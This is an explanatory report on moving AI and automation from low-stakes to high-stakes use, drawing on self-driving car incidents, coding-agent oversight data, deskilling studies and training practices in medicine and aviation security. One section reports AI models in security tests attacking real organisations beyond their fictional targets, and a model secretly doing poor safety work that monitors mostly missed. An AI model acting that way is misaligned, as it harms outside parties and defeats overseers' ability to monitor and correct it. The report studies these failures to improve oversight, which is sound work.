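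Skill at investigating errors should carry over too, provided that staff have practised it. They may get little practice at low stakes because a harmless error seldom seems worth a week's work, as NASA's response to the Atlantis foam illustrates. An organisation could choose a few harmless errors each month and investigate them as though someone had been hurt. Varied errors would give the best practice, and each investigation should continue until the people who might meet the same fault elsewhere have learned what it found and changed what they do.

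The authority to stop a system is the routine least likely to carry over from low-stakes to high-stakes AI by itself. Pausing a tool that drafts newsletters annoys a few colleagues, while halting a hospital's AI system or a benefits office's payments can delay treatment or leave people without money. A reviewer who has stopped the newsletter tool many times has never had to defend that decision to a manager with a deadline. An organisation can rehearse the technical steps while a stoppage does little harm, but it also has to decide in advance who can stop the high-stakes system and who must approve restarting it. The rules should require managers to show that restarting is safe, rather than requiring the reviewer to prove that it is dangerous.

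The most harmful habit an organisation could bring from low-stakes work is judging errors by their consequences. People then tolerate a recurring error because it has never hurt anyone, and they may keep tolerating it when the system moves to work where the error could cause harm. To prevent this, an organisation can list the errors it would not accept in high-stakes use before the first trial, and require someone outside the team to approve any later relaxation of the list.

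## Self-driving cars as a staged deployment

For more than a decade, companies have been moving self-driving cars in stages into settings where an error can kill someone. They first test the cars on closed tracks, then in traffic with a safety driver supervising. Later they remove the driver, usually in an easy district first, and add denser cities and freeways.

Most of these steps make the task harder without changing the stakes much, because even an early test car is heavy and fast enough to kill someone. Moving to freeways raises the stakes most clearly, since crashes at higher speeds do more harm, but it also introduces new kinds of situations.

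### A permit for each step

In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for its cars and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for its passenger service. The main steps below come from the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

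| DMV permit | CPUC permit | Who supervises the car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver (from 2014) | Drivered pilot, free rides only | A safety driver behind the wheel |
| Driverless testing (from 2018) | Driverless pilot, free rides only | Remote staff |
| Deployment (from 2018) | Driverless deployment, paid rides | Remote staff |

The supervisor's job changes when the safety driver leaves the car. A safety driver watches one car continuously and can take the wheel. A remote assistant, as California defines the role, advises a car when it encounters a situation it can't manage. If the car doesn't detect its own mistake, nothing triggers a request for advice. So the supervised stage may improve the car, but much of what the safety driver practised is no use in the next stage.

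California required safety drivers to have training, three years' driving experience and a clean record. These rules select people who drive well, but monitoring a self-driving car is a different skill.

Until 2026, the state set no minimum distance for any stage. Rules that took effect in April require makers of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage, Mishra (2026) reported. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only a rate above 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the rate for human drivers in the cities where the largest operator, Waymo, publishes its figures. A clean record with a safety driver aboard is also partly due to the driver. Besides the mileage, companies must submit a structured argument that their vehicles and operations are safe, according to Sierra Daily News.

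### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

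The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed the software to allow for jaywalking pedestrians, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, which left the safety driver as the only remaining safeguard.

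She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, so more practice of the same kind would probably not have helped. She was on her second lap of an 11-mile test route, on a stretch of road with no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency.

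Uber could have discovered this problem before anyone got hurt. Its cars had cameras pointed at the driver, but the company rarely reviewed the video. It had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which gave the remaining driver more to do and left nobody beside her to notice when she stopped watching the road.

The crash exposed faults in how the car classified pedestrians and when it braked. Uber responded by putting the second person back in the car and monitoring drivers' attention in real time. But Arizona had no process for judging the safety of a test before allowing it, and the NTSB found 20 months after the crash that the state had still done nothing to develop one.

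### Cruise and its regulators

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, won approval to run driverless taxis in San Francisco in June 2022, according to The Drive. By January 2023, the city's transportation authority was warning the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) about emergency calls over driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) recalled that the city had wanted the cars to meet safety requirements before companies expanded.

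In August 2023, the CPUC nevertheless allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, there were reports of cars freezing at intersections and blocking emergency crews, and of a collision with a fire engine. The DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact.

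Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV complained that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, CBS News reported, so the DMV had in effect sent it back a stage.

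Cruise and General Motors commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. The review criticised a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*) but found no deliberate deceit (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*). It was not fully independent. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both companies and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

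The crash revealed a flaw in how the car judged a collision and decided what to do next. It also showed regulators how much they depended on the company's account. If the review is right, Cruise did not intend to deceive anyone, but regulators still can't assume that a company that is open about minor incidents will be open about a serious one.

California's reporting rules had also weakened as the stakes rose. Companies had to report crashes and self-driving system failures to the DMV during testing, but not after they obtained a deployment permit. They kept reporting crashes anyway, but the DMV learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news.

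The 2026 rules extended reporting to deployed cars and gave the DMV intermediate powers, such as limiting a company's fleet, hours or types of road. These powers are similar to the deal the DMV had improvised with Cruise. It took the DMV more than two and a half years to turn its response to a series of lesser incidents into a standing procedure.

### Waymo's expansion and its safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has gone furthest. Streetsblog California (2019) reported that 65 companies had permits to test in California in December 2019, but only Waymo could test without a driver. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reported that Waymo then began taking paying passengers on freeways in all three areas. By November 2026, it was operating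 in 15 cities.

In each new city, Waymo starts with a specialist in the car, then carries only employees, then admits the public. In Houston and Dallas, it invited people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. For all injury crashes combined, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

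| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about nine, is far below 58. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports it must file with federal regulators, and other researchers can download the data. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the cars' advantage over careful drivers is probably smaller. Deaths are too rare to compare, since the national average rate would produce only about three in 271 million miles.

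The early record also predicted the later one well. After Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, close to the 82% that Waymo reports after 38 times the distance. The early rate implies only about three injury crashes, so the close match was partly luck.

### What emerged after Waymo expanded

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke the rules around school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated its whole fleet by mid-November 2025. Most of the incidents federal regulators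 are now reviewing happened after that, and in November 2026 the regulators began investigating whether the update had worked.

The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars had another problem. In May 2026, they drove into active construction zones, and the company paused its freeway service. Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) that a car might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo made changes and resumed freeway service.

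The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. Three happened on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until the company corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and has recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. A second recall covers cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and it still had no remedy at the end of November.

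Waymo's remote staff faced a different problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Staff who can handle scattered requests may have had no practice handling hundreds at once. Waymo later updated the cars to cope better with blackouts, and since July 2026 California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

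The DMV now seems better at stepping in. It restricted Waymo two days after the three cars entered the closed lanes, although nobody had been hurt. It also used a partial restriction, a power it lacked when it dealt with Cruise. This is the best example in the record of an overseer applying lessons from one case to another.

There is less evidence that Waymo or its regulators have learned to check whether a fix works. Waymo's cars kept making errors around school buses and in freeway construction zones after the company made changes to prevent them. Waymo also issued a recall over flooded roads in May 2026, but about two weeks later it suspended service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

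Outsiders also noticed many of the problems. School districts documented the bus violations, and a passing driver filmed the car overtaking the police. Bystanders don't see an AI system assess benefit claims, so an office that uses one would have to find more of the errors itself.

### What three companies can show

Waymo's success is weak evidence for staging in general, because the companies that failed also went through stages. Uber has sold its self-driving business, and Cruise no longer runs taxis. California had 36 companies testing with drivers in June 2026, and only three had ever received a permit to deploy cars without one. Judging the strategy by the driverless taxis on the road today means looking mostly at the company that did best.

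The failures don't show that staging is useless, because no comparable company skipped the stages and nobody knows how many more people would have died without them. Waymo may also have done well because of its engineering, money or caution about when to move to the next stage.

The record doesn't include a low-stakes stage either, at least on public roads. Herzberg died during supervised testing, the stage that was supposed to be safe. Later stages removed the safety driver and added harder places to drive, so they can't show how well people who have supervised a harmless system would supervise a dangerous one.

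Even the safety drivers' progress is hard to judge. California's annual reports counted how often the drivers took control, but a falling count could mean that the cars had improved or that the drivers had become less attentive. The 2026 rules replaced these reports with data on system failures, hard braking and stuck cars. Neither set of data counts the errors that safety drivers should have caught but missed.

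## What the use of AI at work has shown so far

Research on AI at work has the same gap as California's reports on safety drivers. Companies that sell AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code, editing files or sending messages, can record every time a user steps in but can't easily tell which mistakes users let through.

Most of the work in these studies is low-stakes. They compare new users with experienced ones, novices with experts, and people who have AI help with people who don't. None follows the same people from low-stakes to high-stakes oversight.

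### What experienced users do differently

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026, it asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on full auto-approval, and users could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping, and people with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

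Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If this interpretation is right, people have learned when to look closely from months of mostly low-stakes use, and that is one of the four abilities that make up oversight competence.

The same figures are also consistent with people coming to trust the agent and checking less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They may then turn on auto-approval without planning to watch the agent more carefully. Interruptions could still rise, because users on auto-approval can no longer refuse a bad action beforehand and can stop it only by interrupting. The rise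 is also modest. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone or had changed their minds about what they wanted. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

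Choosing between the two readings would require counting the errors that users missed. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake, and that an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. She might interrupt 30 of the 40 bad turns and miss 10, or she might interrupt only 5 and miss 35, with her other 85 interruptions going to slow responses and changes of plan. The log would show 90 interruptions in both cases. An expert could tell them apart by rechecking a sample of the turns she let through, but the study includes no such check.

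Even that count would not show that experience caused the change. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each action. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

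Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company treats both this fall and its customers' growing tendency to interrupt as encouraging. Both may be, but if either a rise or a fall can be good news, the number of interventions is not much use as a measure of oversight.

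Later figures give each reading some support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts. They may well be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most. Careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the actions were harmless. But most people may not notice the harmful ones, since only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers in an experiment refused a plainly dangerous command.

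The closest thing to a count of missed errors in real use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where a separate program reviews each action and blocks risky ones. These figures don't compare new users with experienced ones. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

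Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of labour is reasonable if auto mode catches more problems than people do. But like the Australian Government's guidance, it leaves people to handle serious cases without practice on routine ones. They may lose little if that practice consisted mainly of clicking "approve".

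Nearly all of this evidence concerns low-stakes work. Only 0.8% of the actions that outside developers' agents took through Anthropic's systems appeared irreversible, and almost half were in software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it. In the same study, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If an organisation's high-stakes work is also its most complex, its staff may end up supervising that work the least.

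### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the task seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified" success also needed firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. The figures below are adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job.

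| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Failed with no code written, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

The rating measures how well a person knows the task, regardless of how long they have used AI, so this result isn't proof that practice with AI helps. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used that language counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script has to enforce. The result is therefore consistent with the coding experiment, where programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents.

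The gap between novices and others may be smaller than it looks, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify. Someone who asks for tests will tend to get a higher expertise rating and is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. Claude also considered who corrected whom, which could depend on how well the session was going. Passing tests don't rule out silent failures, so even verified success doesn't measure how well people catch errors.

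Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. A benefits office that moves AI to higher-stakes work, such as deciding claims, may therefore not need its most senior caseworkers to supervise the AI, but the office should be wary of giving the job to people whose main qualification is a year of supervising AI on something else.

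### Skills that fade and skills that never form

If supervisors depend on knowing the work, they have a problem when AI takes over the work that taught them. The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then worked with the software on some dates and without it on others. The study compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after.

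| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without the software, the share of examinations in which they found adenomas was six percentage points lower than before they started using it (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the patients were real, so neither long experience nor high stakes prevented the decline.

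It is less certain that the software caused the decline. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random to work with or without exposure to AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Critics also doubt that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The last row of the table shows that detection was lower even with the software than it had been before anyone used it, although such software usually helps doctors find more. That could be due to chance, or to deskilling that affected examinations both with and without the software, but the patients or the working conditions might also have changed.

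The doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Someone used to the AI drawing a box around each suspicious growth might search less actively without it. That habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished the learning task only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill closest to oversight. The group without AI had run into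 more errors while learning and had to work out the causes themselves.

Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed the task over to it typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things or answer conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of what people would learn over a year. But the study assigned people to its two main groups at random, so comparing those groups gives better evidence about cause than the Polish study does.

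Neither study measured how well people oversee AI, since the doctors were finding adenomas themselves and the programmers were answering a quiz. But the results suggest that a low-stakes period in which nothing goes wrong can still leave an organisation with fewer people able to supervise AI later. A new employee who lets AI draft every refund letter for a year may produce good letters and still not know the refund policy well enough to check a difficult case.

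### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents take actions that can be hard or impossible to undo, so someone has to follow the work as it happens, not just check the final output. That takes sustained attention, scepticism and knowledge of the task. People keep these abilities by using them, but the agent now does most of the work that required them. The supervisor therefore becomes less able to step in, especially in the rare and difficult cases where the agent most needs help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in operators of industrial plants in 1983.

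Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could also make the AI worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make the system produce more output like that, and later errors would be harder to spot. A company that trained its system on a year of careless low-stakes approvals could then face higher stakes with weaker supervisors and a more persuasive system. This is a possible mechanism, and the paper does not show that it has happened.

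Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. This reply is partly convincing, because someone who has learned how one agent fails may have to start again when the next version arrives.

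A better objection is that the evidence mostly concerns people who use AI to do their work, not people whose job is to find its mistakes. For example, the paper cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people using AI to write essays. Those people had stopped composing essays themselves, so the study is little evidence about people who spend the day looking for faults in essays. Overseeing AI can also make people better at it, as in the coding and spacecraft experiments, where people who had already encountered failures caught more of the later ones.

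Whether oversight improves or degrades people therefore depends on how often they encounter errors, whether they find out what they missed, and whether they still do some of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as regular work without AI and rotation between tasks, so they also seem to consider the damage avoidable. Their slogan is too strong as a general law, but for an ordinary low-stakes deployment, where errors are rare and nobody tells reviewers what they missed, it is probably closer to the truth than the hope that practice will be enough.

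### What AI companies missed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Yet AI companies should be well placed to learn from low-stakes AI, because they have run chatbots and coding agents for years, mostly where errors do little harm, and their staff know these systems better than almost anyone.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. Before it releases a model, the company tests how well the model can attack computer systems, using fictional targets on a network that should have no connection to the internet. In these tests, the network was connected by mistake, and the models attacked real organisations.

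Nobody noticed the four incidents when they happened. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic found it in August. It had found the other three in July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed either. The three incidents found in July involved six runs, so someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 at random would have had only about a 4% chance of coming across any of the six.

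The company's main failure was misjudging what needed close attention. It treated the tests as safe because the targets were fictional, and Anthropic now acknowledges that such a setting "may appear to be low-risk" even though a capable agent is dangerous in itself. The stakes rose as the models improved, but the tests still looked much the same.

Anthropic already knew how to catch this kind of behaviour. The safeguards on its public products would have blocked it, but the company switches them off in these tests to find out what a model can do, which left it relying largely on the sealed network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had been building up monitoring of the agents its staff use, but that this work had not covered the tests, especially those that other organisations ran. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy of transfer includes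 how much a person has to remember unprompted. Here, staff had learned a lesson in one part of the company, and nothing prompted anyone to apply it in another.

Experience may even have made the warnings look ordinary. Anthropic had seen and published milder examples of the same behaviour in earlier models, but its checks before release did not reveal anything this serious. It had also considered two versions of the model behind the most worrying incident and picked the one that had less training in accepting limits and did slightly worse on safety tests. The difference was within the variation the company was used to, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out that training a mistake. The choice resembles the decisions about Challenger's seals, where past results helped define what counted as normal.

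Companies also use their record with earlier models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with previous models as one of four reasons to think it very unlikely that the company's models have severe hidden faults in their aims that would show up across many situations. The incidents don't refute that claim, because the company considers the behaviour in them narrower, since the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. But that experience had not prepared the company for how severe the narrower faults could be.

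Anthropic was much better at intervening, and its response is a good example of an organisation learning from another's failure. It began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and identified three incidents the next day. It has since added live monitoring that can end a test, and now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the network is sealed.

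Anthropic took longer to understand the failure. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward believing they were in a simulation. It also said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. An organisation that stopped at the first explanation might have fixed the network without changing the models.

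Other experienced organisations had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, routinely and deliberately allowed internet access in its security tests. In 9 of 43 runs, a model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since ended the practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests that had weaker safeguards than the company's products, and early signs that one team saw but that were not apparent to the people who led a later response. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that its monitors had mostly failed to detect a model secretly doing poor work on some safety research.

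These cases show that years of mostly low-stakes deployment do not guarantee that a company will notice serious errors in a new setting. They can't show that the experience was useless, because no comparable company went without it, and a less experienced one might have done worse or never looked for errors. The models were also becoming more capable, so staff faced a harder job as well as higher stakes. The cases are public because these companies searched their records and published what they found, so it is risky to rank them against companies that have reported nothing.

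The companies also had time to investigate these incidents, which they might not have if AI were used for something more dangerous. Anthropic could investigate the January break-in seven months later, but a hospital would need to find out much sooner if its AI system were ordering the wrong doses.

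## How programmes decide that people are ready for higher stakes

AI companies missed serious errors in a new setting despite years of mostly low-stakes experience, and 20 keyhole operations may not have been enough to prepare surgeons for the first Dutch pancreatic trial. An organisation that wants to know whether its people are ready therefore has to test them. Medicine and airport security already do this, mostly by giving people high-stakes work in conditions that limit the harm from their mistakes.

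### Entrustment in medical training

Doctors in training have traditionally gained independence largely by completing a set number of years. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed basing it on entrustment, a decision to let someone do a task with less supervision because supervisors have watched them do it well.

The procedure starts with a named task, such as handing patients over to the next shift. Several supervisors watch the trainee do it on different occasions, and they or a committee then decide how much supervision she still needs. She may do handovers alone but still need a supervisor in the room when she inserts a chest drain. Supervisors also consider whether she asks for help when she should, because a skilled trainee who doesn't know her limits is dangerous on her own.

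The usual scale has five levels, which an organisation could adapt for people who review AI decisions.

| What the trainee doctor may do | Equivalent for a reviewer of AI decisions |
|---|---|
| Watch | Watch an experienced reviewer |
| Act with a supervisor present | Review decisions that an expert also checks before release |
| Act with a supervisor nearby | Release decisions, with an expert on call and same-day rechecks of a sample |
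| Act alone | Release decisions, with occasional audits |
| Supervise others | Train and recheck other reviewers |

With less supervision, a trainee's mistake is more likely to reach the patient. Entrustment therefore raises the stakes in small steps without making the task harder. A staged deployment of AI should try to do the same.

The reasoning behind entrustment is better established than its results. Supervisors' ratings tend to rise as trainees gain experience, which is what we would expect if the ratings measure skill. But supervisors often disagree about the same trainee, and there is little evidence on whether entrustment improves outcomes for patients. Entrustment also works best when supervisors can see the skill they are judging. A supervisor can see most of the skill involved in inserting a chest drain, but would learn almost nothing from watching a reviewer approve 200 correct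 benefit decisions about how she would handle a wrong one.

### Proctoring and the IDEAL framework

Surgeons learning a new operation often work with a proctor, an experienced surgeon who watches, advises and can sometimes take over. Proctoring is one part of a longer process that surgeons call IDEAL, after its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A few surgeons first try an operation and refine it. More surgeons then adopt it and track their learning. Next, a trial compares it with the established method, and registries help detect rare or late harm.

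The Dutch pancreatic programme followed this framework. According to *Minimally invasive versus open pancreatoduodenectomy (LEOPARD-2)*, experts proctored surgeons in person and remotely. Surgeons learning the robotic version of the operation also took a course on the robot, studied videos and practised on tissue before they operated with a proctor.

The programme was much less careful about deciding who was ready. Its six entry requirements for the trial covered completed courses and numbers of operations, but set no maximum complication rate or minimum score for technique. The organisers collected videos of the trial operations, but planned to have an independent expert score them only at the end. They also already knew that 43% of patients in the training period had had serious complications. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, but it was evidence about patient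 outcomes, which the entry requirements ignored.

The trial's plan for stopping was better. An independent board was to review safety after 25, 40, 80 and 110 patients, and it ended the trial early. An organisation can't be sure that its entry test works, so it needs a similar board with the power to send an AI system back a stage.

In AI oversight, a proctor could independently review the same decisions as a new reviewer during her first weeks of high-stakes work, then compare findings with her. The proctor's log would show how often the reviewer missed something, which a count of completed reviews does not. A new use of AI may have no experienced overseers to act as proctors, but an organisation could borrow people from another that already uses AI for the same work, much as the Dutch programme brought in foreign experts.

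### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work can't show whether they would notice one. Threat image projection solves this by adding an X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the machine then shows a message if she has caught or missed a planted one. This gives managers a measured catch rate and gives screeners practice with immediate feedback.

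Simulated threats are a clever way to test people at high stakes. A screener can't know whether a threat is real until the message appears, so she has every reason to treat it as real, but nobody gets hurt if she misses a simulated one.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested part of the reasoning behind this method on 125 new American screeners. The screeners first searched simulated bags, at most 5% of which contained a threat, without feedback. They then searched a set in which half the bags contained a threat, with feedback, and finally another set in which threats were rare. They did better on this last set than on the earlier sets with rare threats. The experiment varied how often threats appeared, not the stakes, and it didn't track how long the benefit lasted.

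A good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although threat image projection had been in use for years. Projected images test whether a screener recognises a threat on a screen, while an undercover test also covers the body scanner, the bag search and what staff do after an alarm. Organisations that oversee AI should likewise test whether flagged errors get corrected.

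### READY and the success rate of human review

Most tests of AI agents measure how well the agent does alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the agent together with its reviewers. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), comes from the company Scale AI.

In the simplest version, the agent finishes each case and reports how confident it is. The organisation accepts the answer if the confidence is above a set threshold and sends it to a person if not. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

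R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose an organisation accepts 60% of cases without review and 85% of those are right, while reviewers get 90% of the rest right. R is 0.51 plus 0.36, or 87%. If reviewers get only 70% right, R falls to 79%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

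The organisation chooses its threshold using one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The threshold passes only if the lower confidence limit on R, not just the estimate, meets the target. If the organisation adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, it must test the new one on a fresh set of cases.

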